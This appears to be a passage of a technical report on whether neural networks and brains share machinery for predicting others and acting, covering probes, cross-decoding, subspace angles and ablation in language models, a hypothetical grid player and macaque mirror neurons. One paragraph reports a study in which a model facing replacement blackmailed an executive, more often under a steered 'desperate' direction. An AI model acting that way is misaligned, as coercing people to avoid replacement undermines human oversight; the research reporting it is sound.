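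- The network is 65 percentage points above chance when it acts and 55 when it predicts. A loss of ten points is therefore a different share of the two abilities, and the weaker ability may also be more fragile. Besides correcting for this afterwards, the researcher can give the predicting role shorter paths until the scores match. The selection should use properties of the grid, such as distance, because picking the grids that the network got right would tend to exclude exactly those on which it is fragile.
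- The other agent's action may be an input to the network's own choice. If the agents can block each other, a good player first predicts where the other will go and then chooses. Damage to a completely separate predictor would then impair acting as well. To avoid this, the grids should keep the agents far enough apart that neither can affect the other's best move.
- If the network answers both questions in one run, its first answer becomes part of the input to the second. It should therefore answer each question in a separate run.

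The risk from blocking depends on what the researcher wants to know. A game in which the best move depends on the opponent is poorly suited to finding components shared by prediction and action, but it is necessary for testing whether a network *uses* its predictions. Many studies of language models test this use, so they provide only limited evidence about shared components.

### Three designs for language models

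A language model has no obvious equivalent of the two markers, so researchers have to construct the roles. They have mainly done so in three ways.

| Design | Acting role | Compared with | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of turn | The model writes the assistant's reply | The model continues the text in the user's turn | Style and typical content; how much training each kind of turn received |
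| Decision and story | The model decides what to do | The model says what a character will do | "You" or a name; what each party knows and wants |
| Self-prediction | The model answers a prompt | The model forecasts its own answer to that prompt | The form of the answer |

The design with two kinds of turn is the closest to the one with invented markers because the text before the turn can be identical. But the model does not necessarily change roles when the marker changes. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) had 11 openly available models answer a question and then continue the conversation in the user's turn. A second language model judged whether each continuation was a genuine follow-up, meaning that it reacted to something specific in the conversation. Within the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy on school mathematics rose with size from 41.6% to 96.8%. But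 when the researchers always took the most probable next token, five of its eight models produced no genuine follow-ups on these problems. Typical failures included repeating the original question and carrying on as the assistant.

Sampling less probable tokens increased the rate of genuine follow-ups. For one of the larger Qwen models, with 27 billion parameters, it rose from 0% to 22% on the mathematics problems and from 1.5% to 35.9% on a set of difficult science questions. Cutting off the end of the assistant's answer also produced more follow-ups, such as requests to complete it. So the models had some ability to write as a user, but it often didn't appear in their most probable output.

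A researcher who compared activations at those most probable outputs could find a large overlap between the two kinds of turn just because the model was still acting as the assistant. The researcher therefore needs to check that the model is predicting a user before comparing its internals. Shekkizhar and colleagues also scored whether a follow-up was plausible, but a plausible follow-up may not be what a particular person would write. Their main test measures part of the predicting role, but not how accurately the model predicts what someone will write.

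Shekkizhar and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to give better assistant replies over several turns, but didn't train it to write the user's turns. Even so, the user turns it wrote were more often genuine follow-ups. This fits the idea that the two roles depend on some of the same weights, which we already know is true of a chat model. It doesn't show that the same units or procedure produce both kinds of turn, because the training could have changed how the model reads a conversation.

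The second design, with a decision and a story, is easy to run on any chatbot, but its two prompts are difficult to match. Suppose that, in the story, a packet of crisps is mouldy and Mary, who cannot see inside, takes it to the till. An experimenter can ask the model what Mary will do, but can't ask an equivalent question about the model's own decision, because the story has already given the model the information about the mould. Leaving that sentence out of the decision prompt would fix this but make the two prompts different. Differences in goals are easier to match than differences in knowledge, because experimenters can describe both parties' goals in each condition and change only whose move they ask for.

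Self-prediction works as a third condition because it involves the same agent as acting and the same kind of output as predicting others. If a component matters for both kinds of prediction but not for acting, it may have more to do with answering hypothetical questions than with other agents.

### Predicting a partner and responding well to it

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, separate two abilities that earlier tests often treated as one. *Literal theory of mind* is the ability to predict what another agent will do, measured by prediction error. *Functional theory of mind* is the ability to respond well to that agent, measured by *regret*, the reward the model loses compared with the best possible response.

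Their simplest test is 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always makes the same move. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If that move is rock, playing paper scores 1 per round, while random play averages 0 and so has a regret of 1. The researchers also calculated the regret the model would have had by playing the best response to each of its own predictions. The last row of the table is for a simple program that counts what has happened and tries each move early on.

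| Model and prompt | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it had followed its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B, next-token probabilities | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, next-token probabilities | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, question and answer | 59.6% | 0.881 | 0.606 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, reasoning before the answer | 33.5% | 0.648 | 0.998 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |
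| Counting program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |

Llama-2 predicted its opponent almost perfectly but played about as well as random choice. The distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, predicted poorly but hardly ever missed the best move. It would have lost far more if it had acted on its own predictions. This is possible because an agent can learn that paper keeps winning without predicting that its opponent will play rock.

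The experiment can't show that predicting and acting use different parts of these models. To predict an opponent that has played rock forty times, a model only has to continue the pattern, which language models do very well. Choosing paper also requires applying the rules about what beats what. A model could use the same components for both tasks and fail at applying the rules.

In another experiment, Riemer and colleagues told Llama-3 70B which move the opponent was about to make. It still had a regret of 0.238 per round, compared with 0.083 for the counting program, which had to learn the game from scratch. At least part of the gap therefore arises after the prediction. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) lists among the possible explanations that a model represents its partner but does not use this representation to select actions.

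Mixtral's results also depended heavily on the wording. Its predictions fell from 96.7% to 59.6% correct when the researchers asked it a question instead of reading its next-token probabilities, and were no better than chance when it reasoned before answering. The gap between its actual regret and the regret implied by its predictions was 0.49 with the first format and 0.28 with the second, and it reversed with reasoning. A test that used one format for acting and another for predicting could therefore have found almost any relationship between the two.

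Even the first format did not match the roles completely. Riemer and colleagues found that the model's predictions were more accurate after it had made its own move, and they used this order where they could. The prompt for predicting then contained one more move than the prompt for acting.

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same distinction in a more complicated setting. The researchers placed several agents in a simulated house, gave each of them private information and limited the messages they could send. The agents had to arrange objects in a particular way. At the end, the researchers also asked each agent what another agent knew, for example what state the other agent thought the fridge was in. On the harder half of the 300 tasks, none of seven recent models completed any task in all three attempts, although they answered 45% of the questions about knowledge correctly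 on average.

Juneja and colleagues controlled well for difficulties unrelated to other minds. They first gave every agent all the private information and discarded any task that the agents still could not complete, so the remaining failures are unlikely to be just problems with moving objects. But they also generated the tasks from examples chosen largely because current models had failed at them. Failures made up 90% of the examples for the harder half of the tasks and 80% for the standard half. Selecting for failures at acting will produce low scores for acting, however well the models predict one another.

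This selection may have a large effect. On the standard tasks, Gemini Flash did better at acting than at answering questions about its knowledge, succeeding in 42.5% of attempts and answering 27.5% of the questions correctly. On the harder tasks, it did far worse at acting, with 4.2% of attempts successful and 42.5% of answers correct. Completing a task also takes a long series of correct steps, while answering a question takes one, and this difference alone could cause a gap between the scores.

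### Predicting what an uninformed person will do

The story of the mouldy crisps comes from *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 1,147 two-sentence stories in which a character is unaware of something important. Language models wrote the stories, and the researchers kept only those that three people approved. Each story has three questions, each with two possible answers. For this story, the questions are whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and whether it was reasonable if she paid.

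GPT-5, a leading model in 2025, correctly answered 98.5% of the questions about awareness, but only 64.4% of those about behaviour and 40.0% of those about whether the behaviour was reasonable. Chance is 50%. The reasoning model o1-preview scored highest on behaviour, at 84.1%. Reminding a model of its own answer about awareness often helped a lot. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on behaviour from 67.0% to 96.9%, so the model had the relevant knowledge but often did not use it without the reminder.

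These stories work like divergent states because the model is given the fact about the mould, which Mary doesn't know. Scores far below chance are therefore more informative than scores near chance. Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller model from 2024, answered correctly about awareness in 87.2% of the stories but about behaviour in only 23.6%. In roughly three out of four stories, it predicted what someone who knew the hidden fact would do.

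One explanation is that the model predicts Mary's action by working out what it would do itself, without excluding information she lacks. But it might instead choose the answer containing the most striking word in the story, or the action a responsible assistant would recommend. Gu and colleagues suspect that safety training influences some answers, because models predicted behaviour much better in stories about health products. To separate these explanations, one could ask the model for its own decision in each story, and add stories in which an informed person would act irresponsibly. All of SimpleToM's questions are about third parties, so it doesn't test the model's own decisions.

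Inconsistent terms in this literature easily obscure the difference between predicting and acting. Riemer and colleagues classify predicting behaviour as literal theory of mind, while *DialToM* (2026), a test of forecasting in dialogues, classifies it as functional. *DialToM* also describes SimpleToM as evidence of a gap between inference and action, but in this report's terms, the model is predicting on both sides of that gap.

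### Predicting oneself

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can predict its own answers better than another model can. They asked for a property of the answer the model would have given. For example, a prompt might contain a list of countries that the model would continue with "Kenya". To test self-prediction, researchers would show the model the same prompt with a question about the second letter of its answer, and the correct response would be "e". The model can't succeed by giving its usual answer, and researchers can check its prediction against what it writes when given the original prompt without the question.

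Binder and colleagues trained models to predict properties of their own answers, and trained other models to predict the same properties from records of the first models' behaviour. In two comparisons, the models predicting their own answers were right 48.5% and 49.4% of the time, while the other models were right 31.8% and 36.6% of the time. The researchers suggested that this may happen through *self-simulation*, in which a model internally computes the answer it would give and then reads off the property. If so, the model reuses its acting machinery to predict its own behaviour, which doesn't show that it does the same when predicting others.

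The experiment supports this mechanism only indirectly, since the outsiders may not have had enough examples to learn the other model's habits. In a discussion under the post *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a member of the team agreed that acting and self-prediction could well "arise from similar things" inside the model, but said nobody knew what was happening internally. The advantage was also absent for some behaviours, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

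Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, got a much less favourable result with a different kind of forecast. In nine tests of behaviour, they asked models to predict how *often* they would do something, such as give up a correct answer when a user objects. They then calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates across situations, which is 1 for a perfect linear match and 0 for no linear relationship. The average correlation was 0.04 when the models had only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they also saw the exact test questions.

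Blandfort and Pawar also used the same test questions to ask what "capable AI agents in general" would do. These answers predicted the model's behaviour at least as well as its predictions about itself did, with a correlation of 0.28, and so did other models' predictions about *themselves*, at 0.35. Each model's answers about AI in general fitted its own behaviour hardly better than that of other models, with correlations of 0.27 and 0.25, which suggests that it wasn't consulting its own tendencies to answer. The one clear effect of mentioning the model itself was to make its predictions more flattering.

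This looks more like theory-theory than simulation, since the models seem to apply general beliefs about AI assistants to themselves. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, though. A model can work out a single answer in one run and then report a property of it, but it could simulate a rate over hundreds of situations only by going through many of them. Blandfort and Pawar offer a similar explanation. When they trained models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models improved at the kind of forecast they had practised, but the training also changed the behaviour they were supposed to predict.

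For the invented grid player, self-prediction on a single grid is the better test. The researcher would ask the network to predict its own move, then compare the prediction with the move it makes. The most informative grids are the 240, one in ten, on which the player makes a mistake. A predictor that had learned only that this agent takes the shortest path to an apple would predict the best move on these grids and be wrong every time. If the self-predictions usually repeat the particular mistake, they must depend on something that also produces the network's moves, or on a very accurate copy of it.

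### Projecting one's own choice onto others

People tend to overestimate how many others would choose as they do, which psychologists call the *false consensus effect*. Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, looked for it in four language models. In one of their four stories, students choose between writing a paper alone and in a group. Claude 3 Opus estimated on average that 60% of people would write alone when the prompt said it had chosen to do so itself, and 40% when the prompt said it had chosen the group. GPT-4's estimate hardly changed in this story, but each model showed the effect in three of the stories.

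On the simulation view, a network makes this kind of error wherever it does not fully replace its own goals and knowledge with the other agent's. This would naturally produce the invented player's errors in the divergent states, where 14 percentage points of error go to its own best move instead of the expected 8. Projection is therefore a good reason to look for shared components.

This effect does not prove that a network predicts others' actions with the machinery that produces its own. In the study by Choi and colleagues, the researchers wrote the choice into the prompt instead of letting the models choose, because the models nearly always picked the same option and the comparison needs both. The effect may show only that a sentence about one choice makes that choice seem more common. It could also be a reasonable inference, since one person's decision is some evidence about what others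 will decide. A separate predictor could make this inference if it received the network's choice as an input. A predictor that had learned from partners similar to the network would also favour the same moves without using any of the network's action machinery.

A network can also share machinery between predicting and acting without showing projection. Self Other-Modeling predicts what another agent will do by running an agent's own policy with the goals exchanged. If it had identified the other's goal correctly, its predictions would show no pull towards the agent's own move, and its errors would not reveal that the agent's own policy had produced them.

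## Reading both kinds of action from activations

With matched grids, a researcher can test whether the network represents a move it is about to make in the same way as a move it forecasts. The usual tool is a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict something from the network's activations, in this case the move the network will output. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain this information and in what form. The network may not use the information, though, so probing mostly helps researchers decide where to intervene.

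### Training a probe in one role and testing it in the other

The four-layer player is too shallow to show how the answer can change with depth. Suppose the researcher trains a 16-layer player with the same stream of 128 numbers, and it plays and predicts about as well as the four-layer one. The researcher takes the 1,600 grids in which the two agents' moves are independent, runs the network on each grid in both roles, and saves the 128 numbers at the marker's position after every layer. Each run's label is the move the network outputs, whether as its own move or as a forecast.

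The probe has a separate set of weights for each of the four moves. It calculates

score for a move = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₂₈x₁₂₈ + constant

from the activations x₁ to x₁₂₈ and guesses the move with the highest score. There is a good reason to keep the probe this simple. The activations may also contain the positions of the agents, fruit and walls, so a large enough classifier could work out the shortest path itself, and its accuracy would then say little about what the network had computed.

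The researcher trains one probe on the acting runs for 1,200 of the grids and another on the predicting runs for the same grids, then tests both probes on both kinds of run for the other 400. The split keeps each grid together with its twin, in which the agents have swapped places, because otherwise the same path-finding problem could appear in both training and testing.

Testing a probe in the role on which it was not trained is called *cross-decoding*. Its accuracy means little by itself, because a low figure could just mean that the move is hard to read in either role. The *transfer ratio* corrects for this:

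transfer ratio = (cross-role accuracy − chance) ÷ (within-role accuracy − chance)

The researcher should measure both accuracies on the same test runs, comparing how well the acting probe and the forecasting probe read forecasts. A ratio of 1 means that the acting probe reads forecasts as well as the forecasting probe does, and a ratio of 0 means that it does no better than guessing.

Suppose within-role accuracy is 80% at both layer 6 and layer 12, and chance is 25%. At layer 6, cross-decoding accuracy is 69%, so the ratio is 44/55, or 0.80. At layer 12, it is 30.5%, so the ratio is 5.5/55, or 0.10. With only 400 test grids, the second ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.18.

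The player therefore seems to represent moves in much the same way in both roles at layer 6 and in largely different ways at layer 12. One procedure may find the move in both roles, with later layers storing the result in different directions so that a forecast does not interfere with the choice of a move. But two separate procedures that write their results in a common format at layer 6 could produce the same ratios. A ratio of 0.80 does not mean that the roles share 80% of their components.

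The ratio will almost certainly rise again in the last layers, because both roles use the same output weights. Those weights are a linear probe that works for both roles, so a high ratio at layer 16 follows from the architecture.

### How a transfer ratio can mislead

The 1,600 grids keep the two agents' moves independent because the acting probe may pick up the network's own best move even during a forecast. Suppose the probe reads only that move, gets it right 80% of the time, and spreads its errors evenly over the other three moves. If the two agents' moves matched in half the grids, the probe would appear to read the forecast correctly in 43% of all grids, a ratio of 0.33. On grids where the moves differ, its accuracy would be 7%, so a score far below chance on those grids suggests that the probe is reading the wrong agent's move.

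A ratio can also be too low if the marker that indicates the role shifts all the activations at its position. For example, a reading might be +1 for "left" and −1 for "right" when the network acts, but 4 and 2 when it predicts. A probe trained on acting that divides the moves at zero would classify every prediction as "left", so its accuracy would be no better than chance. Subtracting each role's average (0 for acting and 3 for predicting) makes the readings +1 and −1 in both roles, and the probe then transfers perfectly. The subtraction is only safe if the moves are equally common in both roles, because otherwise it removes some of the information about the moves. It seems best to report the ratio with and without the subtraction, because the shift may be irrelevant to whether the roles share a code, but later layers still receive it.

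Role can also leak into the probe if the researcher trains a single probe on both roles. If 70% of the acting runs ended in "left" and 70% of the predicting runs in "right", the probe could score 70% by detecting only the marker. Balancing the moves prevents this, but a pooled probe still doesn't test for a common code. Because its input has 128 numbers, it can learn one format for acting and another for predicting and score well on both.

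Finally, a probe can learn associations that have nothing to do with how the network represents moves. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave every word in a vocabulary a fixed random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Since the labels are arbitrary, the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this one. For the grid player, the researcher could assign a random move to each of the 49 squares and train the probe to report the move assigned to the acting agent's square. If the probe scored 75% on this task, its 80% on real moves would be weak evidence that the network represents moves. This task tests the probe, whereas the earlier control task of naming a square's contents tests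 the network.

### Angles between subspaces

A second approach compares the subspaces that carry the moves in the two roles. The researcher averages the activations over all acting runs that ended in the same move, which gives four points called centroids. After subtracting their common mean, these points span at most three dimensions. The predicting runs give another three-dimensional subspace, and the researcher measures the *principal angles* between the two. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that first pair, and the third follows in the same way. If the columns of A and P are perpendicular directions of unit length that span the two subspaces, then

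AᵀP = UΣVᵀ

and the numbers on the diagonal of Σ are the cosines of the three angles.

Two three-dimensional subspaces chosen at random in a space of 128 dimensions typically lie about 81° apart, so a measured angle of 80° there is not clear evidence of separation. In a recording of 37 neurons, the typical angle is about 73°. The researcher should therefore compare the measured angles with those between random subspaces of the same size.

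Even small angles do not guarantee that the acting probe will read forecasts correctly. If the patterns for "left" and "right" swapped when the role changed, the two subspaces would be identical, with all angles at 0°, but the acting probe would read every forecast of "left" as "right".

In *Progressively shifting patterns of co-modulation among premotor cortex neurons*, Zhao and Schieber (2025) applied this method to mirror neurons. Three monkeys reached for, grasped and manipulated four objects, then watched a person do the same. At each millisecond, the average activity for the four objects defined one three-dimensional subspace for doing and another for watching. In two of the monkeys, these subspaces overlapped only slightly more than random ones throughout the task. The third monkey's subspaces overlapped more.

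### Matching structure, and why four actions are too few

Two subspaces can lie at right angles and still arrange the actions in the same way. To test for this, a researcher measures the distance between every pair of centroids within the acting role and within the predicting role, then correlates the two sets of distances. If "left" is close to "up" and far from "right" in both roles, the correlation will be high regardless of how the two arrangements are oriented.

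With four moves, there are only six distances between centroids. If the centroids are equally spaced, these distances differ only by noise, so the correlation is uninformative.

Rotating one arrangement onto the other does not help. Four equally spaced points form a regular tetrahedron, and any two regular tetrahedra of the same size fit together exactly after a shift and a rotation. In a space of 128 dimensions, all 24 ways of pairing the moves fit equally well, including mismatched ones such as "left" with "up" and "right" with "down". A perfect match would therefore show only that the network distinguishes the four moves in both roles.

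*Canonical correlation analysis*, a common method of alignment, is even more permissive. It finds weighted sums of the activity in each role whose values correlate as strongly as possible across the roles. It can stretch as well as rotate, so it can match any four centroids to any other four if each set spans three dimensions.

This limits what we can conclude from the second half of Zhao and Schieber's study. They used this method to align short stretches of activity from doing and watching. When the hand began to hold the object, the average correlations along three pairs of directions were 0.73, 0.54 and 0.39. They interpret this as partial similarity in how the neurons represent the four movements relative to one another. But with four objects and three dimensions, the method could have aligned the centroids under any pairing of objects. The correlations probably depend largely on how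 clearly the objects' patterns stand out from trial-to-trial noise. Even different samples of watching trials aligned less well with *each other*, at 0.65, 0.46 and 0.24. It would be more informative to compare the correlations with those obtained after pairing each object with the wrong one.

Using more actions makes the test harder to pass by accident, especially if some are held out. In the invented game, the researcher could probe for the square each agent is heading for, fit a rotation between the roles on 40 of the 49 squares, and test whether it maps the other nine correctly. Chance would be one in nine. But a good result would not by itself show that the same components produce both representations. Neighbouring squares are close together on the board, so any two sensible representations of the board will have similar structure.

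### Emotions of the present and the other speaker

An Anthropic study provides many items to compare, because it covers 171 emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for directions corresponding to these emotions in the activations of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. For one part of the study, they had a model write dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, with each party's emotion chosen at random. Because the two emotions varied independently, they could compute four directions for an emotion such as anger: the person's anger during the person's turns, the person's anger during the assistant's turns, and the same two for the assistant's anger.

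The four directions fell into two groups. The direction for the person's anger in the person's own turns was very similar to the direction for the assistant's anger in the assistant's turns. The two directions for the anger of whoever was *not* speaking were also very similar, but directions from different groups were nearly at right angles. The 171 emotions had much the same arrangement in both groups. That comparison uses 14,535 pairs of emotions, while the comparison of the four directions uses only six pairs. When Sofroniew and colleagues replaced the human and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2", they got much the same directions, so neither group is specific to the user or the assistant.

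Within each kind of turn, the study found nearly perpendicular directions for the speaker's and the listener's emotions, rather than separate subspaces for the model itself and others. The direction for the present speaker's emotion was nearly the same in the user's turns, which the model only predicts, as in the assistant's turns, which it normally writes. If the study bears on acting and predicting at all, it suggests that the two kinds of turn share a format.

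The study is about emotions rather than actions, which limits the comparison. The model also read dialogues that were already complete, including the assistant's lines, so it was not choosing its own replies. The directions for the other speaker seem to include how the present speaker might react, so they do not purely represent another's state. The shared structure is also weaker evidence of shared machinery than the number of emotions makes it seem. Sofroniew and colleagues expect that a simple numerical encoding of the emotion words might show similar structure, since fear resembles anxiety in any text.

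Another part of the study links descriptions of others more directly to the model's own behaviour. The researchers derived emotion directions from short stories about invented characters, and these resembled the directions for the present speaker. They then asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Adding the "blissful" direction to the activations while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303.

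In a separate test, an earlier version of the model, acting as an assistant, learned that it would soon be replaced or restricted and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Adding the "desperate" direction made the model more likely to blackmail the executive. A direction taken from text about other characters can therefore change what the model does as the assistant. This is evidence that predicting other characters and acting as the assistant have something in common, though adding a direction may affect a network in ways that its normal activity does not.

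### Doing and watching in the premotor cortex

The most extensive cross-decoding of actions has been done in monkeys. As in the original mirror neuron recordings, the monkey nearly always just watches the action, so prediction remains mostly untested.

In *Non-shared coding of observed and executed actions*, Pomper, Shams and colleagues recorded 177 mirror neurons in area F5 of two macaques. The monkeys lifted, twisted or shifted an object, or watched a person do so. All three objects looked the same, so differences in a neuron's firing could not merely reflect which object the monkey saw. The researchers divided the action into 12 time periods and tested whether each neuron's firing in each period distinguished the three watched actions. It did in 458 of the 2,124 cases.

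A probe trained on the monkey's own actions could read the watched actions in only 64 of those 458 cases, from 32 neurons. In almost all of these neurons, the match was temporary. Only two neurons used the same code for watched and performed actions whenever they distinguished the watched ones. Under a looser criterion, which required only that a neuron have the same most or least preferred action in both conditions, 38 neurons showed some matching and three showed only matching. The matching is rare but real, since both counts of partly matching neurons were higher than chance would produce.

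Pomper and colleagues also trained probes on all 177 neurons together. Within one condition, accuracy reached 100% just after the object arrived at its target position. Across conditions, it peaked at 50 to 60%, with chance at 33%. If we take these peaks at face value, the transfer ratio is between 0.25 and 0.40.

This ratio can change depending on which neurons are selected. They looked for a better-matched group and chose 17 neurons whose codes for performed and watched actions matched. In this group, the probe trained on performed actions read watched actions about as well as one trained on watched actions, so the ratio was close to 1. But both probes were right only 50 to 60% of the time. Most of the information about the watched actions was in the other neurons, in a different code.

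Chatzimichail, Paschalidis and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic population coding of kinematic structure across executed and observed actions*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They analysed 240 mirror neurons from two macaques that performed or watched four grips. Ten directions that captured 67% of the variation in activity during watching also captured 27% of the variation during doing. Ten directions fitted to doing captured 65% of the variation during doing and 33% during watching. Cross-decoding was above chance from the middle of the movement until the end of the hold. They describe execution and observation as partly sharing a population-level geometry.

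However, this cross-decoding depended entirely on 67 neurons, or 28%, that ranked the four grips similarly in both conditions. An equally large random sample of the other neurons gave no significant result. This failure is the more informative result, because similarly tuned neurons transfer well almost by definition. The two studies are also more alike than their titles suggest, since in both, whatever transfers without further adjustment comes from a minority of neurons.

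The studies differ more in what they count as shared. Pomper and colleagues require that a probe trained on performed actions read watched actions as well as any other probe could. Chatzimichail and colleagues also accept codes that match after a transformation. They subtracted the average activity of each condition and used canonical correlation to find ten pairs of matching directions. In the resulting space, cross-decoding was above chance even for the neurons where it had failed before. They tested the alignment on held-out trials, which protects against fitting noise, but they used the same four grips throughout, so the problem of four centroids remains.

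Pomper and colleagues did not correct their cross-decoding for a simple shift in firing rates between doing and watching, so such a shift might explain the low transfer they found. The shift would not affect their looser criterion, which depends only on which action a neuron prefers, and 82% of the 458 cases still had no match by that criterion. The shift is therefore at most a small part of the explanation for single neurons, but correcting for it could still change the result for the whole population.

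The newer study has a confound that the older one lacked. Each grip went with its own object, so a neuron that responded to the sight of a sphere would seem to represent the grip for a sphere in both conditions. Chatzimichail and colleagues acknowledge this, but one of their results counts against a purely visual explanation. When the object first appeared in the watching condition, the neurons carried no detectable information about the grip.

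Other recordings also disagree, and brain area and task seem to matter. Jerjian, Sahani and Kraskov, in *Movement initiation and grasp representation*, found that area F5 represented performed and watched grasps similarly. Albertini, Lanzilotto and colleagues (2021), in *Largely shared neural codes for biological and nonbiological observed movements*, recorded in two other premotor areas and found that different kinds of watched movement largely shared neural codes with each other but not with performed actions. *Shared population-level dynamics in monkey premotor cortex* (2021) reports widely shared dynamics in the dorsal premotor cortex in a task where monkeys pushed on a joystick to steer a cursor. The human recordings in *Hierarchical and Context-Dependent Encoding of Actions* suggest that the overlap can differ between areas of one brain. Activity in the motor cortex was only partly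 aligned between intended and observed actions, while most selective neurons in the superior parietal lobule had the same tuning for both.

*Neural representation of others during action observation in posterior medial prefrontal cortex* (2022) comes closer to testing prediction, because it compared monkeys' neural activity just before another's action with activity during it. The code was stable between the two periods, so neurons that anticipated the action seemed to represent it much as they did when the monkey saw it. But their tuning also depended on who was acting. The result connects predicting an action with observing it, but gives little support to a common code for predicting and doing.

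### Information that a probe can read and the network may not use

These comparisons measure what the activations contain. A network may carry information that doesn't affect its output, for example because an earlier layer computed it for another purpose. If the forecast at layer 6 of the invented player were such a by-product, the transfer ratio would still be 0.80, but the resemblance would not be evidence about how the network predicts.

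In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such a gap in gpt-oss-20b, an openly available language model. The model had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a nine-by-nine grid. There was no other agent, so the study tested only the acting role. The model saw the full grid at every step and reasoned in text before choosing a direction.

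Before the model began to reason, probes decoded with 100% accuracy whether it had the key and whether the door was open, even in situations the probes had not been trained on. After the reasoning, accuracy fell to about 89%, and the model's location also became harder to decode, but its actions fit the decoded situation better. The researchers estimated how much the model seemed to value each situation, then calculated how much value it lost by not taking the best action for the decoded situation. This loss, which they call the belief-action gap, fell from 0.467 to 0.268. Evidently, more readable information about the grid did not guarantee that the model used it better. In three cases, the model's output correctly identified a wall blocking its chosen direction, but the model moved that way anyway.

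Okcu and colleagues used a probe on the activations at the last 12 tokens of reasoning to estimate how decisively the model favoured one action. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the measured values, compared with 0.64 for a baseline that used only the length of the reasoning. But when the researchers then added a direction associated with a particular action to these activations, the model switched to that action in only 3.6% of cases, and a random direction of the same size worked equally well. Replacing a small subspace with the corresponding activations from another run never produced the intended switch, while replacing all the activations at the 12 tokens produced it in 20.8% of cases.

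Changing the text worked much better. The researchers added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched every time when it still gave its eventual action a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases when that probability was at least 0.95.

The model may still use the information at those 12 tokens, and Okcu and colleagues say explicitly that their results don't show that it ignores it. The probe measured how strongly the model preferred some action, whereas the interventions tried to change which action it took, and these may depend on different directions. The earlier reasoning also remained in the text, so attention heads could have recovered the original choice from there.

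## Removing components and comparing the damage

To find out whether a network uses the information a probe can read from it, a researcher has to interfere with its components. The simplest way is *ablation*, which removes a component's contribution and lets the rest of the network run as before. The researcher then tests how well the invented player chooses its own actions and predicts those of others, to see whether it has lost both abilities or only one.

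### Choosing what to remove

The researcher works through four steps:

1. Choose the components on one set of grids.
2. Remove them and run the network on other grids, in both roles and on the control task of naming a square's contents.
3. Repeat this with fewer and with more components, and plot the damage against the number removed.
4. Do the same with random sets of equal size from the same layers.

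Choosing units on one set of grids and testing them on another guards against chance results. If the researcher ranks units by how much damage removing each one does, some will rank high because they happened to matter on those particular grids, and their effect will shrink on new ones. In the invented example, the researcher uses 1,200 of the 2,400 grids for choosing and the other 1,200 for testing, and keeps each grid in the same set as its twin.

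The 16-layer player has 512 units in each feed-forward block, or 8,192 in all, and removing them one at a time takes many runs. A cheaper way to choose is by *task variance*. Let A be the variance of a unit's activation across the acting runs, and B its variance across the predicting runs:

index = (A − B) ÷ (A + B)

The index is 1 for a unit that varies only when the network acts and −1 for one that varies only when the network predicts. A unit with a variance of 0.45 when the network acts and 0.05 when it predicts has an index of 0.8. But variances of 0.0009 and 0.0001 also give 0.8, so the researcher should first discard units that barely vary. An index near zero is also ambiguous, because the unit may vary a lot in both roles or barely vary in either.

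A unit's activation may also vary for reasons unrelated to the move, such as the number of walls. The researcher can reduce this problem by averaging the unit's activation over all grids with the same move and taking the variance of the four averages. Even then, the index is only useful for choosing which units to test.

The researcher picks three sets of 40 units at the marker's position. Sets G and P come from the layers around layer 12, where the acting probe could hardly decode forecasts. G contains the units with the highest index in those layers, and P contains those with the lowest. Set S comes from the layers around layer 6, where the acting probe decoded forecasts well, and contains units with an index near zero and a large total variance.

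### What to put in a component's place

A network can't run with a gap in it, so every ablation replaces the component's activation with some other value. Researchers mainly use four:

- *Zero ablation* sets the activation to zero.
- *Mean ablation* sets it to its average over many inputs.
- *Resample ablation* copies the value it had on another input, picked at random.
- *Optimal ablation* sets it to the constant that does the least damage.

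Li and Janson (2024) introduced the last of these in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They point out that a replacement can do damage in two ways. It deletes the information about the input that the component passed to later layers, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing, so that later layers treat the input as a different one or receive a combination of activations that never occurred in training. All four methods delete the same information, so any damage beyond that caused by the best constant must come from spoofing.

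Li and Janson tested GPT-2-small, an early language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median attention head or feed-forward block, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation, so most of the damage from zero ablation came from setting the output to zero specifically, rather than from losing the information it carried.

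Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the different methods on one scale. Suppose that an invented unit has an activation of 5 when the right move is "left" and 1 when it is "right". Let *m* be the midpoint, 3, let *v* be the replacement value, and let Δ be the activation for the opposite move minus the activation for the current one. The dose is

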